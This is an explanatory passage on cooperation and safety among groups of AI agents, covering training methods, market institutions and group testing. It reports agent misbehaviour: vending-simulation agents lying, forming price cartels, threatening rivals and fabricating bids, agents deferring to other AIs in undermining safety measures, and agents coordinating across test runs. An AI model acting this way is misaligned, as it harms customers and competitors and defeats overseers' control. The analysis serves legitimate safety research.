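In larger groups, the developer must also choose whether α applies to the others' total payoff or to their average. In the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, when one of seven agents contributes a token, its own payoff falls by about 0.77 and each of the other six gains about 0.23. If α applies to the others' total, the agent's objective favors contributing once α exceeds about 0.36. If α applies to their average, the threshold is about 0.77, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. An agent that cares about the average can therefore contribute in a pair but not in a large group, even with the same α.

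### Anticipating what others will learn

Another approach, opponent shaping, keeps the agent's goal the same but changes how it learns. An ordinary learner treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed, while an agent using opponent shaping accounts for the fact that the other agent is also learning, and for how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns.

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the settings that determine how the two agents behave, and V₁ and V₂ for their average payoffs. An ordinary learner looks for the θ₁ that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The best-known shaping method, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018 as *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, looks for the θ₁ that increases:

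V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂)

∇V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises the other agent's payoff fastest, and η is the size of that agent's learning step. The shaping agent thus evaluates each option after the other agent has responded to it.

The difference appears when the two booking agents play many rounds. Agent B currently holds back in 20% of rounds, chosen at random, and its learning step is 0.2. Agent A can either always book extra or copy what B did in the previous round.

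| Agent A's strategy | A's payoff if B doesn't change | How often B holds back after learning | A's payoff then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always book extra | 1.80 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Copy B's last choice | 1.56 | 72% | 2.64 |

An ordinary learner compares payoffs of 1.80 and 1.56 and always books extra. A shaping agent compares 1.00 and 2.64 and copies B, because copying makes it profitable for B to hold back. Foerster and colleagues found that two agents using their method learned this kind of reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while two ordinary learners ended up defecting.

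Opponent shaping avoids the main weakness of reward mixing, since the agent still works for its principal and stops cooperating with a partner that doesn't reciprocate. But the agent cooperates only because doing so increases its own reward. Chris Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that agents trained with a more general shaping method could learn extortion, in which the partner does best by cooperating but the extorting agent takes most of the gain. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents trained to shape others led them into exploitable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and into cooperation in the stag hunt.

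Developers usually don't retrain a deployed language model after each encounter, so a shaping agent might have to influence what its partner remembers within a conversation, or wait for the next update. If both agents try to shape each other, the formula mispredicts how each will respond.

### Practising with strangers

An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn habits that work only with copies. Two robot cooks might learn that the one on the left always fetches the onions. Each then waits when paired with a person who doesn't know the rule. Calvano's pricing programs had the same limitation, since they lost most of their extra profit when paired with a new partner.

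DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2021, which they tested in a cooking game:

1. Train several agents separately, each with a copy of itself, starting from different random settings so that they develop different habits.
2. Save copies of each from the beginning, middle and end of its training, so that some partners are skilled and others are clumsy.
3. Train a new agent with all these partners while their behaviour stays fixed.

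The new agent can't rely on any one convention, so it has to watch its partner and adapt. It cooperated better with people than agents trained by the usual methods did, although no people took part in its training.

Training an agent with varied partners helps more with miscoordination than with conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent that trains with many partners might learn which of them it can exploit. A pricing agent with more varied training might find it easier to keep prices high with sellers it has never met.

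### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

It is easier to test whether agents will cooperate with strangers than to guarantee that they will. In 2021, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 test scenarios set in small two-dimensional worlds. A group of agents trains together in one of these worlds, and then some or all of them play there with unfamiliar agents that the researchers trained in advance. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

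The tests revealed weaknesses that didn't show up in the agents' training scores. Leibo and colleagues also trained versions of their agents that received the group's average reward. These usually did worse with strangers than the selfish versions, partly because of the credit-assignment problem. The exception was Clean Up, a game in which someone has to do unrewarded work for the group. Agents eat apples that grow only while somebody cleans a river, and only agents with the shared reward did significantly better than chance.

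A 2024 contest applied the same idea to language models, using a simulator called Concordia in which agents interact through written dialogue. Entrants designed agents for situations such as haggling over a price, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. The organisers then tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in new versions of these situations. Chandler Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

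Weak enforcement is a serious shortcoming because a considerate agent that can't hold others to a norm is in the same position as the research group that gets 0. But entrants mostly built programs around existing language models instead of retraining them, so the contest doesn't show how much training could help.

### Teaching a language model to negotiate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, did retrain a language model, Qwen3-14B. They wrote no example answers. Instead, the model practised on 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as which of two critical patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. Each negotiation works like this:

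1. Two copies of the model take opposing outlooks from a list of 25 pairs, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. Only the first copy learns from the negotiation.
2. They talk for up to seven turns. After each turn, another model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they have, the first copy writes up the agreement, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't, the reward is 0.

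The score measures "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, the power to act and the ability to adapt and grow. The copies negotiate eight times over each dilemma, and the training compares each reward with the average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

If the eight rewards are 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.66. A negotiation that scored 4 has an advantage of about 1.2, so training makes the first copy's side of that conversation more likely. A negotiation that ended without agreement has an advantage of about −1.2, so training makes the first copy's side less likely. Because training adjusts the conversation and not the final summary, the model should learn to negotiate better, not just to describe deals more attractively.

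The retrained model scored about as well on Collective Agency as a model trained for it alone and was substantially better at resolving conflicts. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also found that solo training could make a model worse at resolving conflicts than it was before. The solo-trained model's answers fitted the intended values but were often too abstract to settle a disagreement. This is fairly direct evidence that improving an agent by a standard for solo conduct can harm a group.

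The evidence that negotiation training solves the problem is weaker. The model practised only with copies of itself, and the test conflicts were structured like those in training. The scoring also gave it no reason to refuse a deal, since even a terrible agreement scored at least as high as no agreement. An agent that had learned never to refuse might accept some very bad deals for its user.

### Learning to defer

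Companies already train agents to work together, at least as subagents that take orders from a lead agent. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that readily drops its own task when another agent assigns it a new one is useful on an authorised team, but other agents can also easily recruit it into an unauthorised team.

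Anderson points to a similar but milder case involving Anthropic. During cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and accounts that other agents had created. He suspects that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, but he doesn't know. He would find it less worrying if subagent training explained the behaviour, because the alternative is that agents learned for themselves that banding together is a good general strategy.

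Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that outside testers ran the model through 346 scenarios designed to reveal bad behaviour. A light review found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour related to undermining AI safety measures, in which Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions. One case can't establish a tendency, but too much deference would produce this kind of failure.

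Subagent training could also make agents harder to supervise. If it rewards them for using few words, they may develop a shorthand that people can't read. Anderson doubts that using another model as a grader would solve such problems. As long as the bad behaviour earns a high reward, agents have an incentive to learn a version the grader misses.

### Competing vending machines

Agents that defer too readily are easy to cheat, so a developer may want to train them to stand up to hostile agents. Anderson illustrates how this can go wrong with Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a year. The agents can email suppliers and one another. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, the instructions included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

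Anderson writes that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic introduced training in business skills and resistance to hostile agents. He writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's account supports much of this. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 had such training, that the training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and that it removed the training for Opus 4.8. But the passage is about Vending-Bench 2, in which one agent runs a business without the Arena's direct competition, and it doesn't mention cartels.

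Not all of the behaviours disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It reports no cases of the earlier deception or power-seeking. One agent wondered whether somebody might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so for fear of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics.

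The training probably wasn't the only cause either. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, coordinating prices and avoiding refunds. Opus 4.6 may have had similar training, but the instructions to compete could also have been enough to cause this behavior.

Removing the training made Opus 4.8 a worse buyer. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. The table shows how much money each model had after a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2, starting from $500, at two levels of reasoning effort.

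| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Honesty does not explain all of this drop. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its records more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. At high effort, Opus 4.8 finished 27% behind, compared with 73% at maximum effort.

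An agent can also do well without lying. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and paying refunds, although it joined cartels. Training that rewards profit presumably needs a separate penalty for fraud, because profit alone doesn't distinguish hard bargaining from dishonest bargaining. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model ethical.

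Later Claude models did some of the things Opus 4.8 had stopped doing. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier, and another that planned to make a rival dependent on its supplies. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while making up suppliers' bids and breaking agreements with rival agents. It is unclear whether either model had training like Opus 4.7's. The models often realise that they are in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real money and customers.

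### Is this still individual alignment?

All these methods change a single agent, but whether they are just more thorough individual alignment depends on the standard for an aligned agent. If an aligned agent is one that serves its principal, reward mixing makes an agent less aligned, because the agent gives up payoffs its principal wanted. Opponent shaping doesn't, since the agent still pursues its principal's payoff. Practice with varied partners mainly improves a skill, which Sourbut and colleagues would count as a capability. If the standard is instead a behaviour specification that requires the agent to consider everyone its actions affect, training it to do so is ordinary individual alignment.

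Even then, a developer has to test how the model behaves among other agents. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 15 aspects of its constitution, including honesty and avoiding harm, but none specifically concerns how the model treats other agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as the company's most aligned yet on an automated audit. The card includes a review by Mythos 5, which recommended acknowledging that the audit had only limited coverage of multi-agent settings. Mythos 5 also mentioned early signs that Opus 5, when directing other agents, can pass their claims on to users without checking them. Anthropic calls the review broadly reasonable and plans to include multi-agent settings in future.

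Making up bids is individual misconduct, like the sabotage in the turf war. But the vending machine simulations suggest that a model's good behavior when tested alone is a poor predictor of how it will treat its competitors.

Training also leaves open who should choose α. When both research groups use the same company's model, the company can set α above 0.4 for both agents. But either group would then gain by switching to a competitor's selfish agent.

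## Rules, institutions and tests for groups of agents

A research group benefits from switching to a selfish agent only while selfishness carries no penalty. If the group lost money whenever its agent booked extra time on the shared computer, even an agent that cared only about the group would hold back. Human societies rely heavily on arrangements like this. Anthropic points out that markets, courts and peer review change what people gain by misleading one another, rather than making anyone a better judge of the truth. Agents don't yet have equivalent institutions.

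### A toll on the narrow road

Pigou's two roads show how a charge can replace good motives. On the narrow road, where a trip takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, suppose the town charges a toll worth another x hours of the driver's time. A selfish agent now compares a cost of x + x with the wide road's constant cost of 1, and the traffic settles where the two are equal:

2x = 1, so x = ½

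This is the best split, with an average trip of 45 minutes instead of an hour. The toll works because it equals the delay that one more car causes the other drivers.

At first the drivers gain nothing. Those on the narrow road spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30, while those on the wide road still need an hour. The whole gain goes to the town, which collects the equivalent of 15 minutes per driver. The drivers are better off only if the town returns the money or spends it on something they want.

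To set the toll, the town must know how traffic slows the road and what an hour is worth to the drivers. These estimates don't have to be very accurate. If the town values the drivers' time at half its true worth, two-thirds of them take the narrow road and the average trip is about 47 minutes, so the toll still achieves most of the possible gain. But the toll has to change with conditions. A fixed charge worth half an hour would also produce the even split. If roadworks then lengthened the wide road to 90 minutes, everyone would return to the narrow road under the fixed charge, while the toll of x would adjust and keep a quarter of them on the wide road, which is the best split.

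Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose similar charges for agents, such as a fee for adding repetitive text to a database that many agents search. Such text makes everyone's searches less accurate and more expensive. The fee would rise with the text's similarity to existing entries. Charging it requires a program that can tell information from padding, and an agent might learn to reword old text until it looks new. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some redundancy is useful. If a second source confirms the first, a crude program would classify it as padding.

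They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. In Anthropic's flooded job queue, agents sent about 20,000 requests for every job the system accepted, so a tax of a tenth of a cent per request would have come to about $20 per accepted job. But the tax would also discourage agents from sharing information, which many groups already do too little.

### Quotas and circuit breakers

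A quota limits use directly, which is safer than a price when overuse could destroy the resource, but the limit has to be right. In the GovSim lake, the fish left after each month's catch double, so five agents starting with 100 tons can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the designer sets the quota at 12 tons each, the stock before fishing falls from 100 tons to 80 and then 40, and the agents can legally empty the lake in the third month. A better rule would let each agent take a tenth of whatever is in the lake. Together they would take half and the other half would double, so the stock would hold steady at any level, but somebody would have to count the fish every month.

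A circuit breaker slows or stops agents when activity becomes dangerous, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Tomašev and colleagues would start by raising fees or limiting the request rate of particular agents, and pause the whole market only in an emergency. They expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want the triggers to change and remain secret, as in a financial audit. This may reduce gaming, but it also prevents honest owners from telling their agents what limits to respect.

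### Deposits, contracts and mediators

Suppose each agent in the booking game must first pay a deposit d, which it gets back only if it doesn't book extra. Against a partner that holds back, an agent then gets 5 − d by booking extra and 3 by holding back. Against a partner that books extra, it gets 1 − d by booking extra and 0 by holding back. Any deposit above 2 makes holding back the better choice in both cases.

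Tomašev and colleagues propose deposits of this kind for high-stakes tasks, with an independent AI overseer to decide whether an agent has acted maliciously or negligently. Mistakes by the overseer make the scheme more expensive. Suppose it catches only a quarter of the agents that book extra and wrongly punishes 5% of those that don't. Holding back then pays only if:

3 − 0.05d > 5 − 0.25d, so d > 10

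An honest group that earns 3 from a booking would have to tie up more than three times that amount, and would lose at least 0.5 of its earnings on average to false accusations. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one.

A smart contract is a program that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. It can check that a file has arrived, but not whether the report in it is good. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore let an AI judge pass or fail the work. Because an agent could earn its fee by fooling the judge, they also want independent bodies to provide the judges and test them strictly.

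A contract also fails when the two sides read it differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes two agents that agree on 18 units of coffee for 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent expects 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent plans to send 18 crates on 3 July.

A mediator can solve the booking game without deposits. The mediator is a neutral program, and each agent may hand its decision to it. If both agents do, the program books only what the groups need. If only one does, the program books extra for that agent's group. When the other agent hands over its decision, an agent earns 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by refusing. When the other agent refuses, the program does what a selfish agent would have done anyway, so the agent that hands over its decision is no worse off. The program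 must be able to make the bookings itself, and both groups have to trust it.

Binding contracts helped most of Tewolde and colleagues' agents cooperate, but the two umbrella shops could use the same tools against their customers. A contract that took a deposit from any shop charging less than €15 would make price cuts unprofitable, so whoever provides the contracts would have to refuse it. A pricing program that served both shops could also act as their mediator.

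### Reputation for agents that can be copied

Reputation discourages cheating because an agent's conduct affects how others deal with it later. It helps most when agents meet too briefly to punish each other directly. It works only if other agents can recognise a cheat, which is hard if the cheat can return under a new name.

An agent can also use several names at once. In a Sybil attack, one agent might register identities A, B, C and D, and have the first three report excellent dealings with D. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. Many of these agents may be harmless, but a system that counts each one as an independent witness would be easy to manipulate.

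Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent, and any agents it creates, an unforgeable identifier that leads to a verified legal owner. This makes false witnesses easier to spot, but it doesn't settle how much trust a copy of an agent deserves. Suppose cheating a customer gains a seller €100 but costs it €1,000 in later business. A single agent then has good reason to stay honest. But a thousand copies that share one reputation could each cheat a customer before the first complaint appears, gaining €100,000 in total while losing only that reputation. A market could limit how many deals an owner has open at once, but this would also slow honest sellers. Another problem is that if an owner replaces the model behind an identifier, the identifier's record describes an agent that no longer exists.

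Even a genuine track record can mislead. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many small deals and then cheats when the stakes are highest. A deposit that grows with the size of the deal would protect against this better than a longer track record.

### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for a long time. In one case from *Governing the Commons* (1990), the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots each September and then all moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The rule was also easy to enforce, because fishers would soon find anyone who had taken their spot.

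Agents could share a job queue in the same way, but a lottery with one ticket per agent would be unfair if owners could copy their agents. If one of ten owners enters 11 agents and the others enter one each, that owner wins 55% of the slots on average. The table lists the eight principles that Ostrom found in long-lasting arrangements and how copying affects them.

| Ostrom's principle | With agents that can be copied |
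|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | The limits must apply to owners, who can always start more agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Carries over, though conditions may change within minutes |
| Users help to make the rules | Votes must belong to people or owners, or copies could decide the result |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Records are easier to keep, but monitors that share a model with the agents may share its blind spots |
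| Penalties that start small and increase | Penalties must follow the owner, since a discarded copy loses nothing |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Carries over, but human arbitrators may be too slow |
| Outside authorities let users organise themselves | Carries over for owners, but agents that make their own rules need supervision |
| Large systems consist of smaller, nested ones | Carries over, for example as rules for a team within rules for a market |

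Most of the principles still work if they apply to owners instead of agents. Penalties are the hardest to adapt. The communities Ostrom studied began with mild ones, which makes sense when people break rules by mistake. But an agent that sends 30 requests a second can send 108,000 in the hour it takes someone to issue a warning. Tomašev and colleagues want markets to rapidly and automatically block agents that breach trust, and to freeze their deposits. Slowing an agent down first seems a reasonable compromise, because it limits the damage and is easy to reverse if the accusation was wrong.

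Reid and colleagues, who draw on Ostrom, doubt that voluntary restraint can work, because an organisation whose agents hold back from a shared resource soon loses out to those whose agents don't. Organisations also have little reason to look for collusion by the agents they deploy, because they usually profit from it.

Outside enforcement reduced collusion in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, but enforcement is easier in simulations. Researchers know every simulated seller's costs and can calculate the competitive price, whereas a real regulator has to estimate it. The threat of punishment, which seems to have restrained Opus 4.8 in the vending machine simulations, deters agents only while they expect to be caught.

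### Who sees the whole task, and who may stop it

Tolls and deposits do little for a team with one owner, since its members have no competing interests. Such teams fail because agents misunderstand one another or lose track of the original request. Rearranging the hierarchy made little difference to Anthropic's game-building swarms or to Shen and colleagues' consulting firms. What each agent can see and what it can stop may matter more than the hierarchy.

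Reid and colleagues illustrate the first point with a contractor who asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney. The assistant passes the request on in plain words to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the assistant had been required to fill in a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have prompted a question.

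In the AI Village in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while people kept telling them there was no list. A form wouldn't have prevented this failure, but a label showing who had made the file, and from what, might have ended the search much sooner. The agents came from different companies, so a mix of models wasn't enough to prevent the error.

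One remedy is a reviewer that compares the finished work with the original request, instead of checking each part against its own instructions. The reviewer should preferably run on a different model, though even that is far from an independent check. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

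Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a lead agent should also shut down every agent it started, and that agents should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach them. People need the authority to pause and undo the agents' work, and enough time to notice when they should. If 100 agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, they make 4,800 requests in an eight-hour day. A person who spends two minutes on each can handle 240, so a firm would need 20 reviewers working without breaks. The firm can send only risky or irreversible actions to people, but then the program that sorts the requests becomes part of the safety system. The firm can test whether tired reviewers still notice errors by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

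### Who can impose the rules

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems by who governs the agents, because this determines which remedies are available.

| Who governs | Example | Who can act | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | A firm's own coding agents | The firm | Working out which agent caused a failure |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace for what passes between them | Joining up records, and preventing collusion |
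| No common authority | Agents that meet strangers on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, helped by voluntary standards | Knowing who the other agent belongs to |

An organisation can move down this table without noticing. For example, a shop may think its customer-service agent talks only to people when some customers have started sending their own agents.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent on the open internet as a possible attacker. An organisation can give its own agent a narrow job with few powers, which is safer but less useful, or let it deal with agents that have adopted the same standards for identity and reputation. Those standards are still immature, and agents are already helping to write the infrastructure. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of publicly available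 tools for agents showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

### Markets built for agents

A more ambitious proposal is to build the market around the rules from the start. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with each other. They ask whether people designed the economy or it grew on its own, and how easily trouble inside it can spread to the human economy. They think the world is heading for a sandbox economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

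In one of their examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday apartment. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only agents use. The first can later spend the money on something its user cares about more. A separate currency might also keep a crash among agents from spreading, though it wouldn't be of much use unless people could exchange it for ordinary money.

Such a market could easily favour the rich. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also point out that no single actor controls how separate the agents' economy is. Building the barriers is therefore a collective action problem. A firm that keeps its agents inside a restricted market may lose business to one that doesn't.

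*Distributional AGI Safety* extends the idea to much more powerful systems. Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialised agents and not as one model. They propose four layers of defence:

- Market design, including charges, deposits, identities and circuit breakers.
- Minimum safety standards for each agent, including individual alignment.
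- Monitoring of the whole market by people and programs.
- Law, insurance and international agreements.

If each of the four layers independently missed one in ten dangerous events, one in 10,000 would get past all four. Far more would get through if every layer relied on the same AI model to recognise danger. Tomašev and colleagues say that the framework depends on the layers having largely unrelated weaknesses. They also say that many of the measures still need development, and they report no trials.

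They also suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful model, because people can observe messages and payments more easily than a model's internal reasoning. This argument has some merit, but somebody has to act on what they observe. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' message board but did not stop the test.

The most serious objection to these markets is that whoever controls the identity register and the circuit breakers could shut out competitors or switch off the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these controls and even use them against others. Their proposal includes several independent overseers, which would make capture harder. But this would also slow the system down, and each overseer might assume that another is watching.

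### How to test a group

Rules designed on paper and the groups they govern both need testing with real agents. The basic test gives the same task to a group and to a single agent on the same model, with the same grading. The other conditions to match depend on the question. Comparing the group with a single agent that has all the facts shows whether the group could have reached the right answer, while comparing it with separate agents whose results are combined afterwards shows what communication adds. A comparison with unequal computing budgets can mislead, as the raw counts of security flaws in Anthropic's experiment would have done.

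The tester then changes one feature of the group at a time:

- Size, because a population of ten thousand can settle on a choice that a population of twenty reaches only half the time.
- The mix of models and instructions, because agents that get on well with copies of themselves may exploit strangers or fall out with them.
- The network, meaning who can see or contact whom. An error that stays in one corner of a sparse network may reach everybody in a dense one.

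Testers can also plant a dissenter, such as an agent that knows a decisive fact the others lack or one that objects to an unethical plan, and see whether the group changes course. Adding dissenters one by one shows how many it takes. The group should face a planted liar too, since a group that gives in to every objector would pass the first test. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which one persuasive adversary lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

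Testers can also cause failures on purpose, such as by removing an agent halfway through or corrupting a message, to see whether the group recovers. They need to examine the record of the whole group. Makins and colleagues, cited by the Cooperative AI Foundation, showed that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

Testing groups takes a lot of computing because they behave differently from run to run, so one success proves little. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. With swarms of 80 agents that work for 12 hours, 59 runs take more than 56,000 agent-hours, and that covers only one group size, one mix of agents and one network. Testing small groups on short tasks takes far fewer agent-hours, but it may miss failures that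 develop only over time or in large groups.

Developers publish little testing of this kind. In late August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that system cards, the documents that developers release about their models' abilities and risks, contained no multi-agent evaluations except Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The Opus 5 tests measure how well agents can work together, but not what a group of agents tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

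A developer willing to pay for thorough tests still can't run all of them alone, because its agents will meet competitors' agents whose design it doesn't know. It can imitate those agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real ones behave. Reid and colleagues recommend that several organisations enter their own agents in shared test environments, and that marketplace rules require members to take part.
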